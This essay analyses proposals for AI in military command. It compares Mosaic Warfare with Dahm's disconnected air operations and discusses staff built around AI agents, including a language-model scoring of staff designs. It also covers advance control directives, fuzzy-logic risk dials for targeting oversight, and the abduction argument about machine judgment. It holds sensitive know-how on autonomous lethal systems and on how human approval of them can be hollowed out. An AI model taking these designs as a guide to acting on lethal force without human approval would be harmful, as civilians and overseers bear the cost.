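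In the last set, teams of two to five officers fought a tournament of 30 one-hour battles for a city, using a prototype planning program. Having more unmanned systems tended to overwhelm the teams, and many players struggled to picture which of their units could communicate and which the enemy could detect. The teams that got the most from the new equipment usually included a specialist in communications or electronic warfare. These results support the claim that people cannot manage many small units unaided. They also suggest that the prototype did not help enough and that expertise still mattered.

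### Crews that expect to lose the link

J. Michael Dahm, a retired Navy officer, proposes a rival design in *Disconnected by Design*, published by the Mitchell Institute (2025), an airpower think tank. He too expects China to attack American networks. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him telling reporters that "you can learn to fight in the dark" when an adversary is going to disable those networks.

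Dahm calls the design *disaggregated collaborative air operations*. Dozens or hundreds of small formations would enter defended airspace. An advanced crewed aircraft such as the F-35 would lead each formation, with older aircraft and drones alongside. Aircraft in a formation would exchange data over weak, short-range, directional links. An air operations centre would broadcast orders and intelligence to the formations, which would not reply.

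The aircraft stay silent because transmitting over a long distance reveals their position to the enemy. A one-way broadcast is also harder to stop, since the enemy has to jam the receivers instead of the distant transmitter. But the operations centre may not know whether a crew received its orders.

| Choice | Mosaic Warfare | Disaggregated collaborative air operations |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the purpose | Commander | Operations centre, by broadcast |
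| Deciding who commands which units | Software, from surviving links | Crewed aircraft lead each formation |
| Combining units into a plan | Software | Pilots, using data the aircraft has merged |
| Choosing the plan | Commander | Pilots |
| Giving drones their tasks | Staff at first, software later | Pilots |

The designs differ most sharply over bidding. In Mosaic Warfare, units bid by telling the software where they are and what they can do, and each message is a transmission that an enemy could detect. Clark and colleagues would limit this risk by passing messages between neighbouring units. Dahm's reasoning suggests that relying on even hard-to-detect links over long distances would be unwise, because they may become detectable.

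Dahm's pilots also rely on software. The F-35 merges data from many sensors and presents its pilot with recommendations and ways to attack targets. But the pilot decides how to use the formation, and Dahm writes that autonomous systems could not yet carry out the concept alone. Dahm was judging the technology of August 2025, and that judgment becomes less reliable as drones improve.

His evidence comes from operations. In June 2025, Israeli F-35s led more than 200 aircraft and drones into Iran, mapping air defences ahead of the main force. Data from the F-35s guided Israeli F-15s and submarine-launched missiles, so at least some of the links were working. The raid shows that a crewed aircraft can direct a mixed force, but it is weaker evidence of how crews would cope if the enemy cut them off.

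Dahm's plan depends on buying more advanced aircraft, defending their bases and sending supplies forward before anyone can ask for them. He also acknowledges an entrenched habit of controlling tactical forces from the top. The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) attributes that habit to better communications, which give senior leaders strong incentives to centralise decisions to manage risk. An organisation that gets used to asking permission is more likely to fail when it loses contact with its leaders.

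### A captain with a local model

The two designs meet in the case of a junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters. Clark and colleagues worry that such officers have no planning staff and will make poor or predictable decisions, so they would give them software to do a staff's work. (Shrinking the headquarters staff itself around AI agents is a separate proposal.)

Suppose the brigade's radios fail at dawn. A captain near a bridge has a drone, two launchers and a planning model running on a vehicle's computer. Such a model will usually be weaker than one in a data centre. The captain's last order was to hold the river until the following night and keep fire away from the town. Enemy columns are approaching both the bridge and a ford, and another company near the ford is also cut off.

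The captain's software has to predict what the other company will do. If both companies' programs had the same data and rules, they could divide the targets without communicating. But suppose only the captain's drone has detected the column at the ford. The captain's program assumes the neighbours have detected it too, so it leaves the ford to them and aims both launchers at the bridge. The neighbours' program has no data on the column, so it also aims at the bridge, and the enemy crosses the ford unopposed.

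The captain could guard against this by aiming one launcher at each crossing, but that would weaken the strike on the bridge. The model can estimate the result of either choice, but the estimate depends on an assumption about the neighbours. The captain has to decide how far to rely on that assumption and whether a weaker strike on the bridge or an open ford would be worse for the brigade.

The purpose may also change. If the division decides to withdraw, the software will keep planning to hold the river. Dahm's broadcast could deliver the new order, but it would not include where the other company had aimed. Without a broadcast, the captain has to infer from what is visible that the old order no longer fits, as junior officers have always had to do under mission command.

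The published accounts of the 2026 trials at Fort Polk and the staff college do not describe a test in which a junior officer was cut off from headquarters. A useful test would give some isolated captains a local planning model and others none, with live opponents and orders that go out of date halfway through. Unlike the CSBA games, it would also have to let captains who dislike all the machine's plans write their own.

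## The view that small staffs should work through AI agents

*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 report by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposed replacing large headquarters staffs with a few highly trained officers who work through AI agents. The proposal is related to Mosaic Warfare, which would split the fighting force into small parts.

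They argue that the staff has kept the shape it had under Napoleon while growing much larger. American headquarters have up to nine numbered sections, from personnel to civil affairs, and each must coordinate its work with the others. With seven sections, 21 pairs may need to coordinate, and an eighth section raises that to 28. Adding officers to handle a new subject such as cyber warfare therefore adds meetings.

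Large headquarters are also easy to find, as Benjamin Jensen, a scholar and Army reserve officer, points out in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures that haven’t changed much* (2025). An image of the electronic emissions of a brigade training at Fort Irwin, California, shows its command posts in bright red. In Ukraine, static Russian headquarters were so exposed to artillery, missiles and drones that one site became known as a graveyard of command posts.

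Jensen expects agents to combine intelligence reports, update estimates and draft plans, which would free officers from making slides and let them ask more "what if" questions. A smaller staff also needs fewer vehicles and radios. But the agents need power and computing, and if the computing is in a distant data centre, they also need a data link. An enemy could detect that link, so a small staff that uses it constantly might be no harder to find than a large one.

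### Three ways to arrange the officers and agents

Jensen and Strohmeyer offer three staff designs, each based on a sociologist's work. They rank the designs by size, with the most people in the Networked Staff and the fewest in the Relational Staff, but give no headcounts.

The *Networked Staff* keeps the sections but with far fewer people, and gives each section its own agent. At the river, the intelligence officers and their agent might estimate that the enemy will attack at the bridge. The estimate goes straight to the fires agent, which picks areas to target, checks how many rockets are in stock and drafts a fire plan. Officers in each section review their agent's output before it reaches the colonel.

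In this design, specialists make most of the judgments, and each sees one part of the plan. The design fails if the enemy cuts the links between agents, and the officers' reviews may slow it down. The sections may also prepare different plans. The fires section could be preparing plan C, the early strike, while the manoeuvre section prepares plan B, the defence in depth, and only the colonel could settle which to follow. The seven functions that Jensen and Strohmeyer assign to agents do not include civil affairs, so no agent would focus mainly on the town.

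The *Relational Staff* replaces the sections with competing teams of agents. Each team covers every function and produces a complete plan within seconds. A human "switcher", probably the commander, sets the teams' tasks and compares the results. In Jensen and Strohmeyer's example, which resembles the river case, one team plans a defence that funnels the enemy into artillery fire, and another plans a strike before the enemy attacks. The colonel can adjust a setting to make a team's plans more varied, or give the team a personal library of historical cases and notes on how the colonel likes to fight.

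This arrangement puts nearly all the judgment in one person, who both asks the questions and chooses among the answers. If the colonel asks only for ways to defend the river, the fighting withdrawal may never come up. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that a commander without enough experience will struggle to ask the right questions. The personal library could make this worse by returning the colonel's own ideas in a more convincing form. Switchers would also be few and hard to replace, so an enemy might try to deceive, blackmail or kill them.

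In the *Adaptive Staff*, a small group of officers steers a planning agent. Other agents check its plans against supplies, the condition of units and the enemy's likely routes, then send back corrections. This continues during the battle. The officers might ask for a defence along the river, learn that one battalion lacks the fuel for plan B, and then tell the planning agent that the division needs the enemy delayed for only two days. The agents would revise the plan to meet that goal.

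Officers exercise judgment through many small corrections, and they can change the problem given to the agents as well as the answer. The weakness is that no plan is ever final. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that agents may delay action while waiting for updates, and that commanders may be unable to trace where a recommendation came from. Both writers want explicit thresholds for when there is enough information to act.

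The colonel would need another threshold to determine when a changed plan requires renewed approval. Suppose the colonel accepts plan B at dawn with an estimate of 200 casualties, and by noon the agents have moved two companies and the estimate is 260. Unless someone has settled which changes must go back to the colonel, the brigade could be carrying out a plan its commander never approved.

### Three language models grade the designs

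Jensen and Strohmeyer's team used language models to both develop and judge the designs. The researchers loaded more than 200 texts on the sociologists, military staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine into Scale AI's Donovan platform, so that the models could look up passages before answering. They asked the models to imagine a staff based on each sociologist's ideas, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, probably of Taiwan; a "firepower strike" on targets such as command centres and supply hubs; and an amphibious landing.

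The team gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The report does not name the versions, but any model available before July 2025 was far weaker than those of late 2026. The models produced the scores, and groups of about ten officers, each with more than ten years' service, discussed the output in three workshops in winter 2024.

| Design | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Overall, as published |
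|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario, although the report's summary and Defense One both say the Adaptive Staff scored highest in all scenarios. The Adaptive Staff still ranks first overall, but its three scores average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, if the scenarios count equally, as they do for the other two designs.

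That first place proves very little. Nobody ran a headquarters, planned against a live enemy or cut a communications link. The models graded descriptions of staffs. Their answers often assumed that the agents would spot Chinese movements or that the network would survive, which a real test would have to check. The differences between designs were statistically significant, with 90 scores for each, but asking three models the same question many times measures how consistent their scores are, and consistent scores can still be wrong. The design may have come first simply because its description promised constant learning and feedback.

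The researchers did not score a conventional staff either, so no experiment supports the report's claim that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large ones. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results illustrative, and their main recommendation is a series of wargames in which rival staff designs face the same threats.

Their discussion of the blockade is more useful than its score. They cite the Soviet submarine commanders who held back during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suggest that the Relational Staff's human switchers could be an important safeguard early in a blockade, when a local mistake might start a war. If so, the best arrangement depends on the mission, and a headquarters may want more human discretion before fighting begins than after.

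The report's backers have an interest in its conclusions. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office supported the work. Matthew Strohmeyer used to direct that office's main series of command experiments, which the report proposes extending, and is now director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells what the report recommends. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) promote the company's planning agents with the same complaint about a staff system from Napoleon's day. These interests are a good reason to have someone else run the wargames, though they don't make the argument wrong.

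### Agents as colleagues

In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025), two officers of the Finnish Border Guard, suggest keeping the planning group but adding AI agents to it, with four people and two agents, or three of each. The agents would take different planning roles and offer different perspectives on the problem. One could keep generating possible enemy plans, from the probable to the improbable, and another could help the group's leader choose a planning method.

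Liikola and Blomvall are more concerned with surprise than with saving time. In February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament, and for weeks Western media called them gunmen or separatists. Liikola and Blomvall think the operation succeeded partly because it fitted no familiar category of war, and that agents less bound by military habit might have helped planners recognise it. Perhaps agents would have helped, but a model learns from what people have already written, and if an agent produced hundreds of improbable enemy plans, someone would still have to decide which to take seriously.

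Their proposal is conceptual, and they offer no evidence for the ratios. They cite an experiment on emergency response by Nathan McNeese and colleagues (2021), in which teams that included AI worked more efficiently than all-human teams and had better shared awareness of the situation, but their members felt less of a common understanding. Weaker common understanding might seriously harm a headquarters, which has to act on the commander's intent.

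An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes what could happen to the people in such a group. Its imagined agent, Niner+, has trained with the commander of a battlegroup (600 to 1,200 soldiers) for years, while the intelligence officer is a young captain whom the commander has known for weeks. When their assessments of the enemy differ, the commander will tend to accept Niner+'s, and over time the staff of ten to fifteen will matter less, though nobody intended it. If the commander is killed, the successor inherits an agent that holds more information about the battlegroup than they do. An officer who defers to it out of habit holds the position of commander without making the decisions.

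### What American forces built in 2026

U.S. Army Cyber Command has come closest to the Networked Staff. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), it began in April with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and has since planned a team of agents to protect networks. Each agent has the same work role as a human specialist. People check the agents' work daily and retrain the agents when necessary.

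Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. As of October 2026, a person still supervised every task. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. He gave no figures for accuracy, and the data in network analysis is much cleaner than the data in a river battle.

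The Pentagon launched a broader project, Agent Network, in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, without selecting targets themselves. Officials also want it to speed up work that now requires manual coordination between teams, the burden Jensen and Strohmeyer most want to remove. But War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

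In July the Army also took COA-GPT, its experimental planning tool, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin. Officers can direct the tool's agents by drawing on a shared map. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no results, and lists the tool's effect on the duties of planning staffs among the questions for future research. These projects show that armed forces can build such agents, but not yet that a headquarters can manage with fewer officers.

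### Whether fewer officers would be enough

Agents that use one another's output also pass on errors. If the enemy parks decoys near the ford and the intelligence agent counts them as tanks, the fires agent will aim at the ford and the supply agent will send rockets there. Because the sections' plans all agree, an officer who checks only whether they fit together will miss the error.

Even without deception, small error rates add up. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If an officer after each agent catches half its errors, the figure rises to about 88%. To do as well, a single officer at the end would have to catch nearly half of the faulty plans, including those that went wrong four steps earlier.

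Jensen and Strohmeyer reply that one team of agents can look for flaws in another's plan, and that audit trails can record how agents reached a recommendation. These checks should catch many mistakes in reasoning, particularly if the teams use different models. They help less with the decoys, because every team would work from the same false reports.

Someone also has to be there to catch the AI's errors, as section chiefs did with the model's draft orders at Fort Polk. A Networked Staff would still have such people, but a Relational Staff would have few or none. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* (October 2026) proposes a compromise that would cut the posts that gather data and assemble briefings but keep the experienced officers who can challenge the results. That is more persuasive than cutting every section equally, but it leaves open how officers would gain the experience, since many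 learn to recognize a bad estimate by writing estimates for years.

A large staff also helps a headquarters keep working when it loses people or its network. If a missile kills the only supply officer in a headquarters of eight, or the network fails, few people are left to plan by hand. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers who can take over when networks degrade, but a smaller staff can take over less of the work. Supporters can answer that small headquarters are harder to hit and easier to spread out. That answer is fair if an army uses the officers it frees up to staff a second headquarters, but much weaker if it abolishes their posts.

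Finally, agents may create as much work as they remove. Jensen and Strohmeyer admit that officers in the Adaptive Staff could face a flood of options and revisions. Somebody must also prepare the data. Before a two-week trial of planning software at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, the vendor cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted written material into a usable format. In a war, the staff or contractors would have to do that job. War on the Rocks' *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) adds that if only some offices automate, teams that depend on each other will work at different speeds. For example, a fires section that revises its plan every minute gains little if the supply section needs an hour to respond.

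Supporters reply that agents can filter their own output and that commanders can choose which tasks to automate. Both are possible, but the published speed claims do not show whether staffs would save work overall. Eubank, for instance, compares two days with six months but does not say how long people then spent checking the agent's work.

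## The view that commanders should set limits in the software beforehand

Most of the designs so far rely on an officer to approve what the machine proposes. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University think approval comes too late to keep people in control. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an essay for Breaking Defense, they call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong."

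Suppose software spends the evening moving the brigade's rocket batteries to where they can hit enemy troops gathering beside the town. At dawn, a major gets a request to approve one strike. The major can refuse, but the batteries are now out of range of the ford, and nobody has dug the positions that plan B needs. The software's moves largely settled the choice between plans B and C hours earlier, however long the major spends on the request.

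Annett and Giordano would build the commander's choices into the software before it starts, an approach they call *Synthesized Command and Control*, or SYNTHComm. Having an officer approve every move instead would give up the speed that makes the software attractive.

Supporters of setting limits beforehand would keep final approval as the last of several checks. In an earlier version, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) still require a person to evaluate and approve the choice of targets and any attack on them.

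### Turning intent into rules

In the 2025 version, system architects write the basic logic, commanders set the mission's parameters and ethical boundaries, and supervisors in the field watch the system and can override or halt it.

The 2026 essay describes the mechanism with mathematics borrowed from signal filters. A(*f*) is what an AI agent would do by itself, sorted by how quickly each part of its behaviour changes. The slow parts include pursuing the commander's intent, and the fast parts include re-aiming a launcher at a column that has just turned. A weighting function W(*f*) turns each part up or down to suit the mission and the acceptable risk. The resulting behaviour is, in effect,

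S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

It is hard to see how a headquarters would use this. A launcher either fires or doesn't, so a weight of 0.2 on firing has no obvious meaning. W(*f*) sorts actions only by how fast they change, so it cannot express a ban on striking the town, which depends on location. The essay also uses S for both the resulting behaviour, in the text, and "supervisory constraints", in the caption to its diagram.

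In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a U.S. Army War College paper from about 2022, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose a method specific enough to program. The commander sets a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much risk is acceptable. For each target the software detects, a controller combines this setting with the software's confidence in the detection to determine how many steps of the targeting process a person must check.

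The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. In the paper's example, a tolerance dial set to 33 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 counts as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules apply, one for each combination of tolerance and confidence, and each has a weight of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Each rule sets checking to minimum (0), moderate (0.5) or maximum (1). If the designers have chosen 1 for low tolerance with moderate confidence, 0 for moderate tolerance with high confidence, and 0.5 for the other two, the average is 0.5, or moderate checking.

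A value between 0.25 and 0.75 means moderate checking, in which a person inspects a step only if the software's confidence falls below a strict threshold or its estimate of the danger to civilians and friendly troops exceeds one. A person always authorises the strike itself.

The weak point of this approach is the sensor's confidence score. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, imagines a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found a truck when the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The controller would require less human checking of the decoys that fooled the sensor best. Lowrance and colleagues also want analysts to spot-check the sensor data, which would catch some of these decoys.

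### A specimen for the river line

Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes recording such limits in an *advance control directive*. This document sets out what an autonomous system may do when nobody can supervise it because it acts too fast, too slowly or out of contact. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast systems down and speeding slow ones up until people could follow each decision. The commander would then sign the directive.

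Devitt lists nine kinds of content, including the system's capabilities, the conditions it can work in, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, and how responsibility for the system's behaviour is divided between the manufacturer and the commander. The fictional example below covers only the parts a colonel would dispute.

| Subject | What the colonel signs | What the software does |
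|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Delay the enemy at the river for two days, until 06:00 on Thursday | Compares plans by their chance of achieving the delay; stops at 06:00 |
| Ban | No fire within 1 km of the town | Discards plans and battery positions that depend on such fire |
| Ceiling | At most 200 expected casualties in the brigade | Discards plans above 200 |
| Preference | Keep a third of the rockets for the second day | Marks down plans that use more, but may still offer them |
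| Assumption | 300 residents, all inside the town | Suspends fire wherever drone reports disagree |
| Stop and ask | Before any launch, and before moving a battery out of range of the ford | Waits for a named officer |
| Lost link | No new permissions | Keeps watching and moving within agreed areas, but does not fire |
| Changes | Any officer in contact may tighten a limit; only the colonel may loosen one | Records who changed what, and when |

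The staff and the engineers would turn each line into coordinates, times and thresholds. A language model could write the first draft, but a mistake like those in the draft orders at Fort Polk could put the ban on the wrong side of the river. The staff would have to test the finished limits, for instance by requesting a strike 900 metres from the town and checking that the software rejects it.

These limits remove plan C and leave A and B. They also let the software offer the fighting withdrawal, because the colonel has asked for a delay rather than for the line to be held. The best argument for the view is that the colonel frames the problem in this way before the software starts work on it. But plan B's estimated casualties are exactly at the ceiling of 200, so an estimate of 201 would remove the plan more likely to succeed, and the colonel might never hear of it.

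### Command without continuous control

In debates over autonomous weapons, *meaningful human control* usually means that a person can supervise a system and intervene in time. Devitt prefers *meaningful human command*, in which a person stays responsible for a system without having to steer it constantly. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues instead use the phrase to mean extending mission command to machines.

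They illustrate this with a fictional driverless vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway through the detour.

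Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success, and for a wounded soldier it probably is. But the limit stopped working as soon as the radio failed. If the vehicle had been a rocket launcher, the late approval would have been useless, because nobody can call a rocket back. The specimen therefore treats moving and firing differently when the link fails.

Devitt's system would not have had this freedom, because it could take only the actions its commander had authorised. Somebody would have had to foresee a blocked road with no radio contact and write down what to do. Her directive is therefore more predictable than Hepworth and colleagues' version but handles surprises less well. Theirs needs a reliable way to express intent in a form a machine can act on, and they acknowledge that researchers have not even defined what a machine's "understanding" of a mission would be.

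Devitt took the idea of setting limits beforehand from advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. She concedes there is plenty of evidence that these directives often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. She replies that people can confine a machine, unlike a patient, to a few tasks they can plan for, such as searching a tunnel for trapped miners.

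Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, also match the kind of human engagement to how much the software does by itself:

| Level | What the software does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Interpret and validate the results |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and hold enforced reviews |
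| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex settings | Validate it before use and limit it by doctrine |

Ranking plans A, B and C is level 2, and carrying out the colonel's directive after the link fails is level 4. The scheme is useful because the requirement at each level is more definite than a "human in the loop". Annett and Giordano also want mandatory human checkpoints where a fight might escalate, and logs that investigators can audit.

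The level of autonomy would change with the mission, with high risk calling for more human involvement and a shortage of time allowing more autonomy. The proposal gives no rule for which consideration should take priority when a mission is both risky and urgent, such as a strike on a fast-moving column beside a town. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, would let authority shift with tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation, but also gives no rule for when these factors conflict.

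### Refugees on the road

At two in the morning, after the colonel has signed the directive, 2,000 refugees arrive. Some crowd into the town, but most stop on the road to the ford, 1.5 kilometres from the nearest house. An enemy column is coming up behind them.

The colonel's ban covers a circle on a map, and the road is outside it. A strike on the road would break none of the limits if the directive lacked the line about assumptions. That line makes the software suspend fire there, provided it detects that the tractors and carts are carrying civilians. A capable model might well detect the refugees without the line, but the directive would still have to let it suspend fire for a reason the colonel never listed.

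The limits now conflict. Suppose that without fire on the road, the brigade would take 190 casualties under plan A, with a 40% chance of achieving the delay, and 260 under plan B, with a 70% chance. The ceiling of 200 casualties leaves only plan A, which will probably fail. If the software treated every limit as a weight, it might choose B, or a strike on the edge of the crowd, without anyone having decided that the delay was worth the casualties. The colonel could rank the limits in advance, with civilians first, then the brigade's casualties, then the delay. But a colonel who set the ceiling at 200 in the evening might accept 260 later that night to protect people trying to cross.

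The division may also want the bridge kept open until the refugees have crossed. A plan to blow it up would not break any limit in the specimen, because the colonel had no reason to include one protecting the bridge.

A captain at the ford can see the crowd, and the colonel may be out of contact. The specimen lets the captain tighten the limits but not loosen them. That protects the refugees, but soldiers can also die if the captain holds fire and the column gets across. An enemy who learned of the rule could send false reports of civilians to stop the brigade from firing its rockets.

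The proponents have partial replies. Annett and Giordano would have the field supervisor step in, and they accept some delay because they think only people can weigh harm to civilians against military need. Hepworth and colleagues would have the machine consult the commander once it reached its limits. Devitt would compare the situation with the scenarios in the directive, but she describes revising the directive for the next operation, not during the current one. The first two replies depend on reaching an officer in time, and setting limits beforehand was meant to make that less necessary. Supporters could fairly add that written orders to human subordinates also go out of date, and that settling the foreseeable cases early leaves the colonel more time for this case.

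### What people have tried

Armies already use the simplest limits. For example, American artillery software can check whether a fire mission breaks a restriction drawn on the map. According to Lowrance and colleagues, leaders usually still confirm with airspace managers and others, probably because they doubt that the software's information is up to date.

The more ambitious parts are still only proposals. Annett and Giordano report no trial of SYNTHComm, and Lowrance and colleagues left experiments with the risk dial to future work. Devitt's directive is a proposed method, and the evacuation vehicle is hypothetical.

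Researchers have, however, tested the related idea of giving software a person's priorities by observing that person's choices. DARPA (2022) launched the *In the Moment* programme to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers, and whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate to them. It began with medical triage, where experts often disagree about whom to treat first. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes test scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of some trait, such as risk aversion.

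In a pilot study by Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 263 civilians without medical training made triage choices and then rated hypothetical decision-makers. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. Smith and colleagues also suggest that explanations help most when people already agree with the machine, but their statistical test found no significant effect of that kind.

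The programme's stronger evidence comes from undated slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They tested 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, on traits such as how far they favoured patients from their own unit. The AI used language models including Mistral and DeepSeek, but the slides do not specify the versions. When the staff had to choose between an AI matched to their priorities and an unmatched one, they picked the matched one 85% of the time. However, the match correlated only weakly with their trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5% of the variation.

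British military medics took part in similar trials in October 2025. The organisers told them only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, was still analysing the results when it published *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* in March 2026.

These experiments support the claim that people delegate more readily to software that chooses as they would, but they do not test whether its choices are good. A medic who favours comrades may prefer an AI that does the same, although the Geneva Conventions allow only urgent medical reasons to decide who gets treated first. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, aims at delegation with no human in the loop, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* by Kitware, one of the programme's contractors. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that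 trusting a system with every kind of problem would require a near-perfect match in values and complete confidence in its beliefs. A match on four triage traits is far short of that, and a colonel could not infer from it how the same software would weigh 2,000 refugees against a river crossing.

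## The dispute over whether a model can supply command judgment

The colonel's directive did not cover refugees on the ford road, so someone has to make sense of a situation nobody planned for. Several scholars of war argue that this requires a kind of reasoning called abduction, which a model cannot do, however good it becomes. They conclude that command judgment must stay with officers.

### The argument from abduction

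*Abduction* is reasoning from a surprising fact to a possible explanation. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, trace the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. If a fact is surprising but would be expected if A were true, there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose an enemy column halts in the open, within range of the brigade's rockets, and stays there for an hour. The colonel can use deduction, which works out what must follow from known facts, to conclude that the rockets can reach it. Using induction, which extends a pattern from past cases, the colonel might infer that the column has run out of fuel, as halted columns often have. An officer using abduction might suspect that the column is bait, meant to make the brigade fire and reveal its launchers.

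The sceptics' argument runs as follows:

1. War keeps producing situations that have no useful precedent.
2. Understanding such a situation takes abduction, because nobody has yet put forward the right explanation.
3. Models reason only by induction, extending patterns in the data they learned from.
4. Therefore a model cannot supply command judgment.

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, makes the fullest case for the first premise in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022). He starts from John Boyd's account of decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means making sense of what one observes, and Johnson thinks it depends on culture, experience and emotion that machines lack. An enemy reacts and tries to change the rules, so even a battle that resembles an earlier one may go differently. There is hardly any data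 on nuclear war. Johnson is more pessimistic than Goldfarb and Lindsay. He doubts that machines can reliably help even with strategic predictions, and he expects the line between a machine's prediction and an officer's judgment to blur.

In *AI Command and Staff*, an article based on wargames at the U.S. Army War College, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) focus on the other two premises. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who studied command decisions since the Korean War and found no meaningful pattern in them. A program that works by finding patterns would then have no patterns to use. They also claim that the design of generative AI inhibits novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances.

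Hunter and Bowen make the boldest version of the argument in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), where they argue that neither more data nor more computing power can turn induction into abduction. Wilcox quoted them with approval in *Neocentaur* (2025), an earlier essay published by the Modern War Institute, and Wilcox and Metcalf cite that essay for their own claim. The three publications therefore repeat one argument rather than confirm it independently.

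The sceptics add the moral premise that command includes answering for people's lives. Wilcox and Metcalf write that the person, not the machine, will brief the plan and own the consequences. Johnson asks which national interests a country should sacrifice its soldiers for and when it should sue for peace, and he holds that no algorithm can encode the compassion and mercy such questions call for. This premise does not depend on whether a model is capable of abductive reasoning, so it would still stand if a model guessed correctly about every halted column.

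### The exercise in which nobody mentioned Taiwan

Wilcox and Metcalf cite one case as evidence that models cannot reason abductively. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army officers training as strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They used Scale AI's Donovan platform, which ran GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in a War College wargame later that month. The students settled on a far less aggressive policy than the model had first recommended, but neither they nor the model mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

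According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the model failed because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, which left it with no pattern to extend. But a large language model of 2025 had been trained on an enormous number of texts about China and Taiwan, so induction should have been enough to connect the two. The students also missed the connection, and nobody concludes from this that Army officers are incapable of abduction. The facilitator noticed the gap by comparing this class with earlier ones, which is itself induction.

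One session cannot show what models will never be able to do. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report what the students asked, and a question such as "what else might China want?" could have led the model to mention Taiwan immediately. Even a claim about GPT-4o alone would need many repetitions, with different prompts and with some groups working unaided. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but it does support the narrower warning that a staff cannot count on a model to point out, unasked, something the staff has overlooked.

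### How models handle surprising facts

The dispute arises partly from how the sceptics define abduction. Wilcox and Metcalf describe it as deciding in the face of "the unknown and unknowable", but neither a model nor an officer can infer the unknowable. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues divide abduction into thinking of possible explanations and choosing the best one, and they find no agreed way of testing it.

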